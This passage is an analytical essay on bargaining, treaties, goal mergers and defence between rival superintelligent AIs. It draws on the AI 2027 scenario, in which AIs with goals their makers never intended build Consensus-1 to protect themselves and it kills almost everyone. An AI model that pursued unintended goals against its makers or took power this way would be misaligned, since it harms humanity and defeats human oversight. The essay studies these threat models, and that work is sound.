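This is a commitment problem, and a deposit could solve it. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums that they lose if they break it, and Assadi points out that peace treaties could work the same way. However, A could gain up to 24 percentage points by seeking more territory later, so it would have to deposit over 24% of the whole territory's value with a third party that neither side could rob.

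AIs that can read one another's programs might be able to commit themselves without a deposit, but Assadi doubts this will be easy. A system built like today's might find its own code about as hard to read and rewrite as we find our brains. Another proposal is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, robots that enforce an agreement by themselves, but each side would have to be sure the other hadn't sabotaged the design.

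A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it could be to check that parties are keeping an agreement. Contestants had to write warhead-checking software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winner's program altered how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick. The joint limits on AI that company employees called for in 2026 would also need checks that a determined cheat couldn't fool.

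### A successor with two parents

Rivals who don't trust each other to keep a treaty could give their power to a new agent that will keep the treaty. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, an American and a Chinese superintelligence have filled the world with weapons by 2029 and agree to stop. Together they design Consensus-1, which replaces them.

The replacement happens gradually, so neither side has to trust the other. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, and one breaks the agreement when both are 30% of the way through. It has 70 units that still obey it, against 130 units made up of the 30 it has lost and its rival's 100. If it waits until both are 60% of the way through, it has 40 against 160. Either side could hide some computers, but Consensus-1 would soon control enough of that side's infrastructure to search for them. The temptation to cheat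 is therefore greatest at the start, when both sides still have nearly all their strength.

Each of the old AIs had goals that its makers never intended, and Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between those goals. The American and Chinese governments believe that it will want both countries to flourish, but the compromise protects the AIs that made it and not the humans, who had no part in it. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

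Humans do better in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 follow-up to that scenario, because one of the three negotiating AIs, Elara-3, works for them. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it gets only a quarter of space for humanity, while the other two AIs get half and a quarter. They can demand more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of war and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything.

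In the earlier example, suppose A, which has a 60% chance of winning, counts the suffering in a war as a further loss of 0.2. Fighting is then worth only 0.28 to A, and if B knows this, it can hold out for up to 72% of the territory. Openness about strength helps rivals avoid war, but if A also has to be open about how much it hates fighting, it may have to give up a lot of territory for peace. This gives gentle agents a reason to send a tougher negotiator.

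In the follow-up, the three AIs instead keep their own goals, and Consensus-1 guards the borders between them. To do this, it must run on most of the world's AI chips, which factories need nearly a year to make. Until the chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut cables in the rest. Even a successful agreement can therefore cause heavy losses while the parties build the system that enforces it.

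### Whether a merged goal is still the original goal

Suppose the book-lover and a rival that loves music build one successor to pursue both goals, with weights of 60% and 40%. They have to be careful about what the weights mean. If the successor tries to maximise 0.6 × books + 0.4 × music, and a book costs as much as a concert, every unit it spends on books adds 0.6 to its score and every unit it spends on music adds only 0.4. It will spend everything on books. The music-lover should insist on something more like

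score = books^0.6 × music^0.4

which falls to zero if there is no music at all. A successor that maximises this score spends 60% of its resources on books and 40% on music.

By the definition of goal stability, the book-lover has given up part of its goal. Its successor would refuse to close every concert hall to make room for shelves, which the original would have done. But if the book-lover had the same prospects in a war as A, fighting would have got it an average of 48% of the resources for books, while the merger gets it 60%. Like Omohundro's defeated system, it accepts a changed goal because doing so serves the old goal better than its real alternatives would.

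The merger might look worse later if the book-lover was growing faster than its rival, because it could have got better terms by waiting, and a permanent successor keeps the weights that each side's goals had at the merger. But if the book-lover was falling behind, as a eudaimonic agent among ruthless ones might be, merging early stops the decline.

A border guard like the one in the follow-up lets the book-lover keep its whole goal and pass it on to its successors. But the book-lover must accept a fixed limit on its territory and depend on a guard that doesn't care about books. If the guard's goals drift, nobody will be strong enough to correct it. The AIs in the follow-up are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1.

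Agents lose less by compromising if they want different things. Two of the AIs in the follow-up have little interest in Earth, so they let Elara-3 keep it. A book-lover and a music-lover might trade a planet with good forests for one with good acoustics. Assadi also suggests that rivals' moral views might converge as they learn more. That would leave them little to bargain about and make coordination much easier, but it would protect the book-lover's goal only if the others came to share it.

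### Bargaining with locusts

Carlsmith argues that nobody can coordinate with locusts, because they don't regret the waste of competition, which gives other rivals a reason to stop competing. He suggests they would also enjoy an arms race, because they love building weapons. He compares them to a leopard, which won't start cooperating just because someone has cooperated with it.

This is a good reason to think that locusts would refuse to slow down, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to divide territory. If B in the example is a locust that wants to consume as much as possible itself, it gets 0.32 on average by fighting and 0.40 by accepting the 60/40 split. Fighting gives it less because war destroys things it wanted to eat.

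The calculation changes if the locust is pleased whenever resources disappear, whoever destroys them. It then counts the fifth that war destroys as a gain, so fighting is worth 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52 to the locust and 0.48 to A. These values add up to 1, so war wastes nothing that either of them values, and an agreement would save nothing for them to share. Carlsmith's claim is right about this kind of locust but too strong for one that wants to do the consuming itself.

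A border with the second sort of locust might still not last. An agent that wants to enjoy its territory for billions of years always has something to lose by breaking a treaty. A locust consumes its share as fast as it can, and after that it has no territory worth protecting. A locust that had used up everything would be unable to fight, but one that planned ahead would keep some resources back for an invasion. Its neighbours would therefore need an enforcer, or good defences that lasted longer than the locust's food.

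One of Carlsmith's listeners pointed out that the first locusts would probably like growth for its own sake but also want something to enjoy afterwards. They would still have something to lose by fighting, so they could bargain. Another listener suggested that everyone else could tolerate a wide variety of goals and agree to keep out only locusts. Carlsmith thought a ban on a narrow range of goals would be easier to live with, but he wanted to check the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage before relying on it.

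### How cheap defence protects costly goals

Suppose an attacker must spend ten units of resources for every unit the defender spends. The book-lover owns one unit and uses a tenth of it for defence. A rival would have to spend at least one unit to capture the remaining 0.9, so it would lose resources by attacking, however rich it was. The book-lover can spend the other 90% on books forever and never has to grow as fast as its rivals.

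Defence that takes fewer resources than attack works much better against greedy rivals than against hateful ones. A rival that hated books might attack even at a loss. If it owned 99 units, it could overwhelm the book-lover, whose single unit would hold off only ten even if all of it went to defence.

Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time farmers couldn't cross the sea to the most isolated islands, and some Andamanese still live by foraging. The sea stopped being a strong defence when other people built better ships. A defensive advantage that depends on what attackers can't yet do may disappear in the same way.

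Defenders also have to be ready in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between powerful AIs in which the first one attacks as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

attack time < defence time + the defender's lag

where lag is how far behind the defender started. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A defender that started 15 days late is ready on day 25 and survives. One that started 25 days late is ready on day 35, which is too late, even though defence takes a third as long as attack.

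More rivals make attack less attractive, because a would-be world ruler has to beat them all. If it has a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 35% chance of beating all ten. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to choose defence, since preparing an attack may leave it open to a rival that attacks first.

### Wars between galaxies

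The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) examined how a war might go between two civilisations with nothing left to invent, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. He concludes that defence takes far fewer resources than attack if the defender is well prepared.

The attacker's most powerful weapon is a laser that draws on stars across its galaxy. At the power Millidge assumes, it could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and the defender would get no warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. So the laser can hit stars and planets, which follow predictable paths, but not billions of small habitats that change course at random.

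A solid projectile can steer towards a moving habitat, but it travels more slowly than light. If it travels at 90% of light speed and the defender sees the launch, the defender has over 250,000 years to respond. Pushing the projectile off course is enough to stop it hitting the habitat. Changing its sideways speed by one metre per second a year before impact makes it miss by more than twice the width of the Earth, unless it has the fuel to correct its path. Invasion ships are even easier to stop because they have to brake, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

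Such a war would use more resources than the attacker could win. In *War in space*, a commentary on Millidge's analysis, Rob Wiblin notes that even a civilisation that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. One that wanted to stop its neighbour from doing something might achieve this with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. Millidge allows that an attacker willing to use the resources could keep up a siege almost indefinitely.

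Staying safe makes a civilisation think more slowly, in addition to reducing the efficiency that Greenblatt worried about. It has to scatter to avoid lasers, and minds work faster when their parts are close together. This hampers some goals more than others. The book-lover can keep copies of every book in a billion moving habitats, but someone who wants to preserve the Earth itself has to defend a large target on a predictable orbit.

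The defender's advantage shrinks at shorter distances. Between stars five light-years apart, an attacker aims at where its target was ten years earlier, and projectiles give much less warning. Millidge still expects defence to have a small edge. His analysis assumes evenly matched sides and leaves out spying, hacking and alliances, and he cautions that he isn't a physicist. If he's right, civilisations in different galaxies could leave one another alone, while rivals within one galaxy might still need a treaty or a government.

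Defence protects only what an agent already holds. If the book-lover safely keeps 100 star systems while others settle the rest of the Milky Way, it ends up with roughly a billionth of the galaxy's stars. Strong defence makes this loss of share permanent, because latecomers can't take stars that others have settled. It also protects locusts that arrive first as well as it protects anyone else. Wiblin expects holdings to be almost permanent after the settlement period, which may last a few million years.

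Assadi adds that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, and might not be willing to. They could avoid the race by agreeing how to divide unclaimed space, but they would have to agree before Hanson's settlers were out of reach.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

An agreement to divide space would need an enforcer, and a strong enough enforcer is a government. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence in its territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls well short, because it can withhold help from a country that tries to build nuclear weapons but can't use force to stop it. Assadi thinks that global bodies able to enforce their decisions directly would amount to a world government. From 1781 to 1789 the American states had a common Congress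 that could ask them for money but couldn't tax them, and Assadi isn't sure whether they were one state or several.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton suggests a more practical test: whether any member, or any group likely to act together, could break the treaty and survive as a rival. Suppose ten equal powers agree to ban locusts, and any nine can stop the tenth if it breaks the ban. If the powers could stop every kind of threat to their arrangement this reliably, the ten together would be a singleton, even though each ran its own affairs. But if five of them could leave and survive as rivals, the ten would still be independent powers with a treaty, and the old competitive pressures could return.

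A treaty's scope matters as much as its strength. Ten powers might perfectly enforce a ban on one weapon while still trying to outgrow one another, so the ban wouldn't give them world control. To remove the threat from rivals completely, they would need the power to block every route by which one member could come to dominate the rest. An enforcer with that much power would be a singleton, even if it imposed few rules.

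Consensus-1 passes this test in both scenarios. It runs on most of the world's AI hardware, and no party could defeat it once the replacement was complete. Agents that accept such an enforcer still end up under world control, though they helped to design it while they were strong enough to refuse.
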